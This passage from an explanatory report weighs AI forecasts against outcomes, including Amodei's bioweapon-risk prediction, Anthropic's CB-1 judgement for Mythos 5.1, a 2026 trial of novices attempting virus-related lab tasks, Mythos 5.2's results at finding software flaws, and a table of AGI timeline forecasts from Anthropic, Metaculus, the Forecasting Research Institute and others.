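In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate there was a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would within two to three years be able to supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack.

Anthropic began to act as though this might be right in May 2025, just before the period started. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make such a weapon, though it had not established that the model could. By September 2026 it had judged that Mythos 5.1 had what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, which would require AI to replace the rare experts needed to develop a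 new weapon.

The best experimental evidence is less alarming. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps, but those differences weren't statistically significant either.

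The trial suggests that in mid-2025, when Amodei's period began, a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle. A chatbot can explain how to grow cells, but a beginner may still contaminate them. The trial can't show what happened with the much better models of 2026, though, and so few people finished in either group that it could also have missed a modest effect.

"Partly met" seems the fairest score, because Anthropic's judgement and the trial are about different things. "Meaningfully help" is a lower standard than filling in "all the missing pieces", and Anthropic was grading its own prediction. But Amodei forecast a risk, and only if there were no safeguards. Anthropic's public models now block most biology research requests, so the absence of an AI-assisted attack would not count against his forecast.

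Anthropic's accompanying forecast of dramatic advances in cybersecurity came true early. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as saying that the model had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for new flaws. Mozilla has worked closely with Anthropic, so Grinstead's assessment is a partner's, but Mozilla's engineers can check for themselves whether a reported flaw is real.

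### How independent forecasters compare

People without an AI company to promote have mostly given later dates, though they were often forecasting something harder to achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

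"Every" occupation is a harder standard than Anthropic's "most disciplines", but that difference can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The experts may have been too slow to change their minds. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, answer exam questions, resolve ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game. A general system must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so the later date is partly a forecast about robots.

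The AI Futures Project's scenario put AGI in 2027, close to Anthropic's date, but one of its creators later moved his estimate back. After METR's report, thezvi calculated in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's speedup of research was several months ahead of that scenario. He also noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

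Others projected the new trend forward. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

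| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to the public in March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Cotra, if acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | By about November 2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Anthropic's research close to fully automated | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Altman to Trump, as reported | AGI, undefined | By January 2029 |
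| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The extrapolations are the least reliable entries because they assume that nothing will interrupt the trend. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures both predate METR's report and might have changed after it.

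Altman's reported forecast looks more likely to come true than Anthropic's, mostly because it allows nearly two more years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, it would have ten months to develop that system into something Trump could call AGI before he leaves office.
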